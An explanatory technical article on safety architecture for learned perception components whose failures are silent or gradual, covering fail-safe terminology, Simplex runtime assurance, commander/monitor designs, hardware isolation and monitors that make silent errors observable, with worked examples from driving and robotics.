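# Safety architecture for learned components whose failures are silent or gradual

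## Fail-safe design and the components it does not fit

Fail-safe design arranges a system so that, when a part fails, the system moves into a safe state, meaning a condition it can stay in without unacceptable risk. Railway signalling is the classic example. Much of safety engineering assumes either that designers can achieve the same elsewhere or that a failing part will at least give some sign of it. Learned components, which get their behaviour from training on data, often meet neither assumption. Such a component, for example the neural network that picks out pedestrians in a car's camera images, can keep producing plausible outputs that are wrong, or get worse gradually without breaking at any particular moment.

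### A railway signal and an obstacle detector

Many railways control their signals with an electrical circuit in the rails. A power source at one end of a section of track sends a current through the rails to a relay, an electrically operated switch, at the other end. While the current holds the relay in place, the signal can show "proceed". When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, the current bypasses the relay, and the signal goes to "stop". *Track-circuit*, an early American patent, describes a signal that gravity, a weight or a spring moves to "stop", so it can reach its safe position without power.

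Network Rail's *Track circuits explained* (2019) lists the common faults as a broken rail, a blown fuse, faulty electrical parts, a stolen cable and a loose connection. Each breaks the circuit, so the signal turns red as it would for a train on the track. This delays trains, which stop at the red signal until staff signal them by hand at reduced speed, while technicians look for the fault.

The arrangement works because "proceed" requires a current, and the usual equipment failures cut it off. But crushed leaves or ice can form an insulating layer on the rails, which according to Network Rail makes the circuit unreliable. If the layer keeps the wheels from connecting the rails, current still reaches the relay and an occupied section can appear empty.

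A camera-based obstacle detector in a car reverses the logic of the track circuit. For every camera frame, a neural network returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The car's planning software brakes for or steers around whatever is on the list, and treats an empty list as a clear road. The track circuit allows a train to move only when it detects that the track is empty, whereas the car proceeds unless the detector reports an obstacle. If the detector misses a pedestrian on an otherwise empty street, it returns the same empty list as it would if nobody were there.

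Training the network to mark stretches of free road instead is of limited help, because a "free" label can be wrong just as a "pedestrian" label can. Training can make one kind of mistake rarer by penalising it more heavily, but nothing in the network pushes its mistakes towards caution in the way that losing current makes a relay drop to its safe position.

### Fault, error, failure

The vocabulary for such cases comes from dependability research, the branch of computer engineering that studies when people can justifiably trust a system's service. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. A *failure* is an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the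 judged or supposed cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for a long time before something activates it.

Suppose the detector's training images contained hardly any people in reflective clothing at night. That gap is the fault, and it stays dormant until such a person steps into the road. The network then computes internal values that do not represent the person, which is the error. The detector fails when it outputs its list without a box for the person. That failure is an external fault for the braking software, and the car fails too if no other sensor makes up for it.

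Avižienis and colleagues judge whether a system's service is correct by its function, which is what people intend the system to do. A component can meet its written specification and still fail if the specification describes the function badly. People may recognise such a failure only from its consequences. This matters a lot for learned components, whose specifications are unusual.

By the same authors' definition, a system is *fail-safe* when its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, with harm roughly equal in size to the benefit of correct service. The more common definition, that a failure leads to a safe state, is nearly equivalent wherever the system has a safe state and can reach it. A stopped train is in a safe state, but a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is not, and an aircraft in flight has no comparable state. When a system has no safe state it can reach,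 designers aim for *fail-operational* behaviour, in which the system keeps performing the needed function after a failure, perhaps in reduced form. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) gives the example of switching to a second, different model or to a simpler controller without AI. It uses a separate term, *fail-degraded*, for a car that slows down, leaves a longer gap and asks the driver to take over.

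The terms *fail-silent* and *silent failure* are easy to confuse. A *fail-silent* component stops producing output when it detects a fault, and other parts can notice the missing messages and act. A *silent failure*, as writers on AI now use the phrase, is a wrong output with no sign that it is wrong, which is close to the opposite. Yang and Wang describe it as a confident but wrong output with no crash, exception or error code. In older work, Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for the delivery of no service at all, and they call a failure without warning "unsignaled". In their vocabulary, the missed pedestrian is an unsignaled content failure, while a fail-silent detector would have sent no list.

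### Why a learned component does not fail safe

A neural network returns an answer for every input. A typical classifier gives each class it knows a raw score, then divides the exponential of that score by the sum of the exponentials for all the classes. The resulting confidences add up to 1 for any image, and they depend only on the differences between the raw scores. For three classes, raw scores of 9, 5 and 5 give the first class a confidence of 0.96, and so do raw scores of −5, −9 and −9. An object outside the known classes still gets one of their labels. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) mentions a dog that crosses the road in front of a model trained on the street scenes of Cityscapes. That training set had no category for dogs, so any label the model gives the dog is wrong.

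A detector can be highly confident in a wrong label. Yang and Wang ran a standard pedestrian detector through 100 difficult scenes in a driving simulator, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. They required it to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. It fell short in 31 scenes and gave no internal sign of trouble in any of them. In two of these, it labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. A check for low confidence would miss such errors, and the monitor that Yang and Wang built missed both. The scenes were artificial and chosen to be hard, so the proportions are weak evidence about real roads.

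Engineers also cannot list a network's failure modes from its design. The customary tool, failure mode and effects analysis, lists the ways each part can fail and traces the consequences. The list is short for a track circuit. Engineers can list the hardware faults of the detector's camera and processor, but the associations the network has learned from its training images are not in the design documents. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system for telling bears from dogs that had learned from its training photographs to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

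Correctness depends on data as much as on code. For a learned component, the training examples replace a written functional specification. The National Academies point out that this specification will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser scanner reading. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training points should get a response between their labels. Training also tends to reduce the overall error rate by allowing more mistakes on rare cases. When the mix of cases changes, the error rate can rise without any change to the code, as happens when a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital is used at a hospital with many veterans or rural patients. Such a mismatch between training data and the data met in use is called distribution shift.

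Ordinary software also contains design faults that testers miss, and it too can return a wrong number without warning. It differs from learned components mainly in what engineers can check an output against. A programmer knows what each variable stands for and can add a test that rejects a negative distance. But the National Academies observe that it is unclear how to specify formally that an image contains a car. Engineers therefore rely on testing to verify learned components. Testing assumes that the data vary in every important way that future inputs will, and nobody can check that assumption before deployment.

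### Silent and gradual are separate properties

A failure is silent if no mechanism signals it, and gradual if it develops slowly. The obstacle detector has both silent and signaled failures, and each kind can be gradual or sudden.

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | A camera cable comes loose, frames stop arriving, and the software raises a fault code. | A memory leak slows the detector hour by hour; a timer registers the late frames and the car signals a degraded mode. |
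| **Silent** | The car turns into low sun and the detector drops a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row, with no error code. | A detector trained on summer images misses more people as the weather cools and they put on winter clothes. |

The glare case comes from Yang and Wang's simulations, and Ferreira and colleagues mention the change from summer to winter clothing. Designers can change one property, silence or gradualness, without changing the other. For example, the memory leak would be a silent, gradual failure without the timer, which makes somebody aware of the leak but does not change its pace.

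Gradual failure is hard to describe as a single event because it consists of individual failures, such as missed pedestrians, becoming more frequent. Avižienis and colleagues cover this with a second-level definition, in which a *dependability failure* occurs when service failures become more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Somebody must therefore set an acceptable rate before anyone can say that a gradual failure has occurred, and a single miss cannot show that the component has exceeded that rate.

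A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) illustrates silent failure on public roads. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, and Tesla gave it a "degradation detection system" to recognise impaired visibility and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. The warning system has to handle both sudden and gradual loss of visibility, because glare can overwhelm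 a camera within a second, while fog and dust often thicken along a road.

NHTSA has not established a defect. It upgraded the investigation in March 2026, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that it now covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the first phase. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, still refers to an "alleged defect" and notes that the drivers may have been unaware that conditions had impaired the system. In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to describe which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise. A complete answer may not exist for a learned component, because nobody can determine all of those conditions from its design.

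### Two hard cases

Some detectors abstain, sending "unknown" instead of a label when their confidence falls below a threshold. Whether such a detector is fail-silent depends on how well low confidence tracks error. Suppose a detector processes 10,000 frames, would mislabel 100 of them if it never abstained, and abstains on 500. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, the 500 will include about 5 of the wrong labels. The other 95 will be among the 9,500 labels it delivers, so the error rate is still 1%. If confidence tracks error well, the 500 might include 90 of the wrong labels, and the error rate among delivered labels falls to about 0.1%. The detector abstains equally often in both cases, so the abstention rate alone is not evidence of safety.

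A detector's confidence probably tracks some kinds of error better than others. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only the aspects of an image that its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones only in other respects, the network represents it as familiar and its confidence does not drop. A detector that abstains when its confidence is low may therefore be fail-silent for blurred images but not for a pedestrian it labels a statue. Abstaining also does not protect anyone if the car's planning software treats "unknown" as an empty road.

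The other hard case is a component that works well on average but fails for one rare group. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, reports that automatic emergency braking for pedestrians cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. IIHS tested three cars at night with a dummy in different clothing. Two of them struck it in most runs, and according to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*, neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The third avoided contact in all but one run. The result shows that a system can reduce crashes on average and still fail almost completely for road workers at night, though the sample is small and the test does not show that a learned component caused the misses.

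An average can hide a detector's failure on a small group. Suppose a detector finds 99.5% of 9,950 ordinary pedestrians and none of 50 in reflective clothing, for an overall rate of 99.0%. If night-time roadworks raise the share of pedestrians in reflective clothing from 0.5% to 10%, the overall rate drops to about 90% with no change in the component. Under the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, every missed person in reflective clothing was a service failure from the first day, even if the specification required only 99% overall. In that case, the specification was also faulty. The failure is silent but not gradual, because the detector was never any better for this group. The National Academies therefore recommend separate accuracy targets for separate scenarios.

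### Four design responses

Avižienis and colleagues offer three remedies for a system that depends on a part that is not dependable enough: improve the part, depend on it less, or add means of tolerating its failures. Better data and training improve the detector but do not make it fail-safe, so the design around it must provide much of the safety. Designers can add a separate monitor that watches the component and hands control to a simpler fallback when it raises an alarm. They can add signals that tend to change when an output is wrong, such as a tested measure of uncertainty. They can add a second channel with other sensors, training data or methods, which may be right where the first is wrong. They can also limit what depends on the component, for instance by keeping the car slow enough to stop for an obstacle that the detector reports late.

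## Pairing a learned component with a monitor and a fallback

The Simplex architecture lets an untrusted controller run a machine as long as a simpler controller could still bring the machine to safety. Lui Sha and colleagues proposed it in the 1990s so that engineers could test new controllers on safety-critical equipment. Engineers now also use it to put neural networks in control of robots and vehicles without proving anything about the networks. Simplex belongs to a wider family of designs called *runtime assurance*, for which ASTM has published an aviation standard. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting what the learned controller may do rather than fully verifying it.

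### Three parts and one condition

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a Simplex system. The high-performance controller, here the learned component, does the job well but has no guarantee. The safe controller, or fallback, is simple enough for engineers to analyse with classical control theory, and it may do no more than stop the machine. The monitor selects which controller is active.

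In each control cycle, sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position and speed. The learned controller and the fallback each compute a command. The monitor then checks whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe after the learned controller's command takes effect. If so, the learned controller's command goes to the motors or brakes. If not, the fallback's command goes instead, and the learned controller regains control only once the machine is well clear of danger.

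Simplex is useful against silent failures because the monitor does not need to judge whether the learned controller's command is correct. A wrong command does no harm as long as the fallback can still recover from its effects. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback while the machine is still in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. The set of such states is the *recoverable region*.

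Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback brakes at 6 m/s². A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2a), which here is 625/12, or about 52 m. If the monitor takes 0.2 s to respond, the car covers another 5 m before it starts to brake, so the switch must come at least about 57 m from the obstacle. In general, the minimum distance is vL + v²/(2a), where L is the delay. If the switch came at 50 m, the car would have 45 m left for braking and would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

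A weaker fallback forces an earlier switch. If the fallback brakes at only 3 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 104 m, and the monitor must switch 109 m from the obstacle. A monitor still set to 57 m would let the car hit the obstacle at nearly 18 m/s. The weaker fallback also restricts the learned controller even when that controller makes no mistakes, since the car must either keep 109 m clear ahead or drive more slowly. With only 57 m clear, its speed limit would be about 18 m/s. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about Simplex in general, that the learned controller's freedom depends on how much of the recoverable region engineers have certified. To enlarge the certified region for a mobile robot, the paper proposes switching between several certified fallbacks.

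### Finding the edge of the recoverable region

A stopping distance is a very simple recoverable region. Nesti and colleagues worked with a harder one for a rod balanced upright on the end of a rotating arm. The state has four numbers, which are the angle of the rod, the angle of the arm, and the speed at which each angle is changing. The learned controller was a small neural network. The fallback was a linear controller, which multiplies each deviation from the upright position by a fixed factor and adds the results.

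Nobody can write down the exact recoverable region for this system, but engineers can compute an ellipsoid that lies inside it. The ellipsoid is the set of states x for which xᵀPx is less than 1, where P is a matrix that an optimisation program chooses to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The value of xᵀPx is 0 when the rod is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor switched to the fallback when the value reached 1, and switched back only when it had dropped below 0.1, to keep the two controllers from alternating rapidly. In one run, someone pushed the rod and the neural network drove the system towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the rod back upright, and the network then resumed control.

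Nesti and colleagues point out that a guarantee would require the monitor to test the predicted next state, because one bad command could move the rod out of the recoverable region between checks. They left out the prediction because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was a cautious estimate. The problem never occurred in their experiments. For the car, checking every 0.1 s could add as much as 2.5 m to the switching distance, unless the 0.2 s delay already includes the time between checks. The ellipsoid also depends on a mathematical model of the machine. When the researchers varied the model's parameters by 5%, the fallback recovered from every boundary point they sampled, though they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

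### Commander and monitor

In automated driving, a similar design is called *commander and monitor*, or *doer/checker*. *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, describes a version in which the commander processes sensor data and plans the car's trajectory. The monitor has two parts. One processes sensor data in a simpler way to map the free space, where the car can drive without a collision. The other, the checker, forwards the planned trajectory if it lies entirely inside the free space and discards it otherwise.

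Every trajectory has to pass through the checker, so Mehmed and colleagues expect engineers to build it to ASIL D, the strictest level in the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262. The design tolerates any failure of the commander, so engineers can build that part to a lower level, which saves a great deal of work. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) cites expert estimates that moving software from safety integrity level 2 to level 3, on the four-level scale of the industrial standard IEC 61508, may double its development cost.

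The pair is fail-silent because the checker can only forward the commander's trajectory or withhold it. Mehmed and colleagues assume that at most one of the three parts fails at a time. If the commander plans an unsafe trajectory, the free-space map is correct and the checker withholds the trajectory. If the map is wrong, the trajectory is safe, and at worst the checker withholds it needlessly. If the checker itself fails, its design ensures that it sends nothing. A silent failure in the commander therefore either does no harm or becomes a missing output. A missing output does not stop a moving car, so a backup system must then take over.

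The design's safety depends heavily on the assumption that only one component fails at a time. If low sun causes errors in both the commander and the free-space map, the checker can compare an unsafe trajectory with an equally wrong map and forward the trajectory.

A simple monitor is also less precise than the commander. It may draw too large a margin around a parked car and reject a safe trajectory. If the vehicle then brakes hard, the car behind may hit it. Mehmed and colleagues reduce such false alarms by giving the monitor's free-space map to the commander, which plans only within the area both maps mark as free. An error in the monitor's map can shrink this area but cannot add free space to the commander's map, so it cannot lead a correct commander into an obstacle. They checked this logic with a formal proof on an abstract model, so the proof does not show how often two real maps would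 overlap enough to drive in.

### What isolation requires

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when a safety guarantee depends only on the checker and the fallback. One requirement is a no-bypass rule, under which the learned component can reach the motors or brakes only through the checker. They show that the probability of a safety violation during a run is at most the sum of the checker's error probabilities over all its decisions, plus the remaining risk in the design-time analysis of the fallback. The learned component does not appear in this sum, so developers can retrain or replace it without repeating the safety argument. But the checker must be very reliable to keep the sum small. At ten decisions a second, an hour contains 36,000 decisions, and keeping the sum of their error probabilities below one in a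 thousand requires an average below about 3 in 100 million.

A checker's effective error rate is also higher when the learned component can try again after a rejection. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands, and a planner submits one unsafe command after another until the checker accepts one. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe command gets through is 40% within ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% within fifty. Ordinary retries have this effect even if the planner is not searching for commands that defeat the checker. Wan and colleagues recommend that the checker certify a set of commands in advance and that engineers control the probability that the set contains any unsafe command. The planner can then choose any command in the set.

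Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network, the monitor and the fallback on one chip, using a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides a computer into virtual machines. The network runs in a "rich" virtual machine with ordinary Linux, its many libraries and, in one of the two test systems, an internet connection. The monitor and the fallback run in a "safe" virtual machine, which also handles the critical sensors and the motors. Each virtual machine has its own processor cores and memory. The network sends commands to the safe side through a buffer it can write to, and receives measurements through a second buffer it can only read. For the balancing rod, the monitor also checks that new commands keep arriving, so the fallback also takes over if the network crashes or responds late.

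Researchers tested this arrangement on a small wheeled robot in their own laboratory corridors. The monitor used only lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It capped the robot's speed at 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s as obstacles came closer, and stopped the robot when an obstacle entered the innermost zone. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the robot, the monitor triggered a stop within one 0.1 s lidar cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor still enforced the caps and the robot finished its route. These tests were demonstrations and give no failure rate.

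The hypervisor isolates computing, but the robot's network and its monitor still use distances from the same lidar. The researchers leave lidar faults to a separate detection module. The two virtual machines also depend on the same chip, so both fail if it does.

### Which faults each variant covers

*SafeDSE* is a tool that chooses safety patterns for software and assigns their parts to processors. In its catalogue, the faults a checker protects against depend on where the checker is placed. The catalogue distinguishes random hardware faults, such as a core breaking down, from systematic faults, which come from the design of a processor type, its programming tools or an algorithm. A "card" here is a group of processor cores that share power and a clock. The table covers all the catalogue's protective patterns except majority voting among three versions.

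| Pattern | Placement | Integrity level | Faults covered | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doer with checker on the same core | Same core | 1–2 | Systematic | Active |
| Doer with checker on another core | Different cores | 1–2 | Random hardware | Active |
| Doer with diverse checker | Different cards and core types | 1–2 | Both | Active |
| Doer with isolated high-integrity checker | Different cards | 3 | Random hardware | Silent |
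| Low-integrity doer with two checkers | Checkers on different cards and core types | 3–4 | Both | Silent |
| Two full copies that must agree | Different cards and core types | 3–4 | Both | Silent |
| Two pairs of copies, one on standby | Different cards | 3–4 | Random hardware | Operational |
| One copy with another on standby | Different cards | 0–1 | Random hardware | Operational |

The first two rows contain the same software and differ only in its placement. A checker on the doer's core can catch a systematic fault because it uses a different algorithm, but a broken core disables both doer and checker. The low-integrity pairs fail "active" rather than "silent", so having a checker does not guarantee that a doer/checker pair is fail-silent. The chip that Nesti and colleagues used has separate cores but apparently no separate card, which would place it in the second row rather than the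 fourth.

Isolation also affects cost, because IEC 61508 requires software of different integrity levels to meet the highest of those levels unless engineers show that the parts are independent. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki apply this rule to each core and accept certified partitioning as evidence of independence. Without such evidence, a neural network that shares a core with a level 3 checker would also have to meet level 3, and it is hard to see how it could, since engineers cannot verify it by the usual methods.

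None of the rows fully covers the case where a detector misses a pedestrian because of its training. Two copies of the same network on different processors would both miss the person, so their outputs would match and the system would continue operating. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki exclude design faults that recur in every implementation of the software, since only diverse development can address them. A checker with a different algorithm might help, but its task in the catalogue is to detect an *implausible* output, and an empty list of pedestrians is plausible.

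### Why perception is hard to check

For perception there is often no simple checker, because judging whether the road is clear is itself the hard task. The stopping-distance rule needs the distance to the obstacle as an input. No sensor directly measures whether a road is clear, the way sensors measure the angles of a balancing rod. In the design by Mehmed and colleagues, the final comparison is simple, but it relies on a free-space map that needs its own sensor processing and can itself fail. If engineers build that map with a second neural network, they add a second component that they cannot verify.

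A result by Wan and colleagues sets a limit for any monitor, learned or not. Suppose a clear road and a blocked road produce such similar sensor readings in heavy rain that any monitor's chance of letting the car proceed differs by at most 10 percentage points between them. If the monitor may let the car proceed on a blocked road at most 5% of the time, it can let the car proceed on a clear road at most 15% of the time. A better algorithm cannot raise this limit, so the car needs more informative sensors or must stop most of the time in such rain.

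One response is certified control, in which the learned component supplies evidence that a simple checker can test. Two other approaches keep the Simplex structure but change the monitor. One narrows the monitor's task, and the other gives it more information.

### Perception Simplex: verifying a narrower function

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reduces the monitor's task to determining whether an obstacle exists and how close it is, because a car can avoid a collision without knowing whether the object ahead is a truck or a wall. The monitor may report an obstacle as closer than it is, which only reduces performance, but any overestimate of the distance must be strictly limited. The paper examines four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control for which investigation reports were public. In three, the system had not detected an obstacle in its path. In the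 fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ignored her as a result.

The narrower task suits an older geometric algorithm that requires no training. A lidar sends out laser beams at different vertical angles. A line between the points where two neighbouring beams land is almost level on flat ground and steep on the front of an obstacle. The algorithm marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. From this geometry, the researchers derived a guarantee that the algorithm detects any obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ ax + b, where a and b depend on the lidar and the car. The learned driving software stays in control as long as it has also detected every obstacle that the monitor classifies as a collision risk. Otherwise the car brakes to a stop.

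The guarantee holds only up to a certain speed, which comes from solving the stopping-distance equation for v:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the braking rate (not the constant from the height condition), L is the delay, and D is the distance at which detection is certain, minus a safety margin. In the simulation, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s, the limit for the rear of an ordinary car was 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. That limit implies certain detection from about 21 m, although the lidar's nominal range was 100 m.

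The researchers ran 2,400 simulations with a car standing in the road. When they deleted the obstacle from the learned detector's output and the initial speed was below the limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked immediately. Above the limit, collisions were more frequent than with immediate braking. They also tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather recordings from the self-driving company Waymo, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles on a possible collision course. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 themselves and attributed 153 to labels larger than the object and 10 to objects that the algorithm had split in two, so they counted no obstacles as missed. They had excluded about 5,200 obstacles that were too close for the roof lidar.

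The guarantee applies only to obstacles above a minimum height that are stationary or moving away. It also requires the lidar beams to return from the first solid object they hit, which fog and dust can prevent. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. With the simulation's other values unchanged, the maximum speed would be about 12 m/s at a range of 10 m and less than 4 m/s at 1 m. The system also needs a way to detect fog and lower the speed limit, which the researchers leave to other work.

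Perception Simplex does not correct classification errors either. If the learned detector labels a pedestrian as a statue, as happened in the simulations by Yang and Wang, both layers still detect an object there, so the monitor does not intervene. The car may still avoid a pedestrian who stands still, but the label gives no indication that the pedestrian might step forward.

### Synergistic Simplex: letting the monitor use learned outputs

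A monitor that detects only the presence of an obstacle will stop the car too often, for example for a vehicle parked beside the car's lane. Lane positions would help, but they come from a neural network. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states that ISO 26262 and the aviation software standard DO-178C prohibit a safety layer from using outputs that engineers cannot verify, because such outputs can introduce new faults. A wrong lane boundary could lead the monitor to place an obstacle in the neighbouring lane when it is directly ahead.

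Their proposal lets the monitor use a learned output only if that output neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. Lane detection qualifies if it forms a separate branch. The monitor may not use outputs from upstream of the detector, such as sensor data prepared by a learned step, because one fault there could mislead both the detector and the monitor. It also may not use downstream outputs, which depend on the detector, because these would create a loop that their analysis cannot handle.

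Under these rules, the monitor still protects the car when only obstacle detection fails. When lane detection fails too, neither version of Simplex gives a guarantee, but Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane detection fault leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the probability that an obstacle detection fault does, and f₃ the probability that a lane detection fault misleads the monitor. If both functions fail, the probability of an unsafe action is f₁ in Perception Simplex, f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ in Synergistic Simplex, and f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no monitor. With illustrative values of f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, these probabilities are 50%, 70% and 90%.

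The researchers tested the idea in a driving simulator with a learned driving system called TransFuser++. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the system's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design 10 times in each scenario. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned system alone crashed every time, and both Simplex designs stopped every time. With the obstacle beside the lane, no design crashed, but Perception Simplex finished the route only once because it usually braked to a halt. Synergistic Simplex finished 7 times because it released the accelerator instead of braking for obstacles in neighbouring lanes. The learned system alone finished all 10 runs and took about 10.5 seconds, while completed runs with either Simplex design took about 15.

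When the monitor rejects an action, it also sends the obstacle's location back to the learned planner and requests a new plan before it brakes. TransFuser++ could not accept such input, so Bansal and colleagues tested this feedback with a different planner and simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. Their proof assumes that the check never accepts an unsafe plan. If the check wrongly accepted 5% of unsafe plans, one retry could raise the risk of accepting one to almost 10%, for the reason Wan and colleagues give.

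The gain in the lane experiment is large enough to be convincing despite the few runs, but the experiment provides little evidence about the new risk. The researchers assumed correct lane detection throughout, as well as working sensors and stationary obstacles, and tested only in clear daylight with no traffic. They defend the first assumption by comparing lane detection to brakes, which Simplex designs have always assumed to work, and argue that a car with faulty lane detection is in danger whatever the monitor does. But a learned lane detector can fail silently, in ways that are much harder to list than the ways a brake can fail. Lane and obstacle detection can also fail together, even if a diagram shows them as separate branches. In the experiment, one neural network did both using the same camera and lidar data, so a single cause such as glare could plausibly disable both at once.

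## How a silent error can be made observable

A silent error has no symptom, so a monitor can catch it only by measuring something else that tends to change when the output is wrong. For example, in a pedestrian detector, the camera image may be unusually dark, the confidence score may drop, or a detected pedestrian may vanish between one frame and the next. The monitor's usefulness depends on how closely the measured quantity tracks the errors that matter, which researchers can determine only by comparing alarms with known correct answers.

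Such comparisons need two numbers, coverage and the false-alarm rate. *Coverage* is the share of the component's dangerous failures that the monitor catches in time. A dangerous failure without a timely alarm is a *miss*, so 95% coverage means 5 misses in every 100 dangerous failures. A *false alarm* is one raised while the component is performing acceptably, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that trigger one. Coverage means little on its own, because a monitor that always sounds the alarm has 100% coverage but is useless.

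### What a monitor can measure

The simplest monitors only compare the input with the training data. For example, a program can compute an image's brightness and raise an alarm if the value lies outside the range of the training images. A more complex monitor uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. After training on ordinary street scenes, it rebuilds similar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large rebuilding error triggers the alarm. Input monitors are good at catching sensor defects and bad weather, and Ferreira and colleagues mention one that finds water droplets in driving images. They would probably miss a pedestrian in reflective clothing on an otherwise ordinary road, because the image as a whole resembles the training images. They also don't examine the detector, and two networks can learn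 different features from the same images.

Other monitors use the detector's internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. A *box monitor* records the smallest and largest value of each activation over the training images, and raises an alarm when a new image produces a value outside that range. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far new activations lie from the average for a class, relative to how much the activations normally vary. If an activation averages 10 for cats with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is suspicious, but with a standard deviation of 6, 16 would be normal. These monitors can catch an unfamiliar object if it produces a combination of activations that no training image did.

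Out-of-distribution detectors miss an object that the network represents as something familiar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as stranger than an image from a familiar class about 54% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. The network could tell cats from trucks without learning anything that separates cats from dogs.

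Confidence is the easiest signal to obtain because the detector already computes it. A monitor can use the highest class score, the gap between the two highest scores, or the spread of results when it runs the network several times with random parts switched off. In one of Yang and Wang's simulations, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. A threshold of 0.8 would catch that drop but would accept the confident "statue" label. According to Ferreira and colleagues, confidence methods have shown promise on unfamiliar and corrupted inputs but seem to do worse at finding the model's actual errors.

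A monitor can also check whether outputs agree with physical rules or with earlier outputs. A pedestrian cannot disappear from the middle of the road within a tenth of a second. In an electricity network, the energy leaving a node cannot exceed the energy entering it plus whatever its storage releases. Yang and Wang's monitor tracked objects over time, so it caught the error when the detector lost the pedestrian in the glare of a low sun, because the pedestrian had vanished without leaving the area. Comparing outputs over time does not catch an error that stays the same from frame to frame. For example, if the detector never picks up a pedestrian, the monitor has no track that could break off.

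Finally, a monitor can check whether the system is within its operating domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. The monitor compares measurements such as speed, position or rainfall with written limits. These rules are simple enough for engineers to verify. For example, the monitor can reject an aircraft's landing approach as too steep without examining the camera image. It misses every error that occurs within the limits and any breach that the sensors don't detect.

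Disagreement between redundant channels can also signal an error. Each of these checks covers one case or a short run of cases at a time, so a slow rise in the error rate may show up only in trends over many cases.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Much of the research on monitors concerns *out-of-distribution detection*, or recognising inputs that do not come from the same distribution as the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should instead detect wrong outputs, because an unusual input is only a rough sign that the output is wrong.

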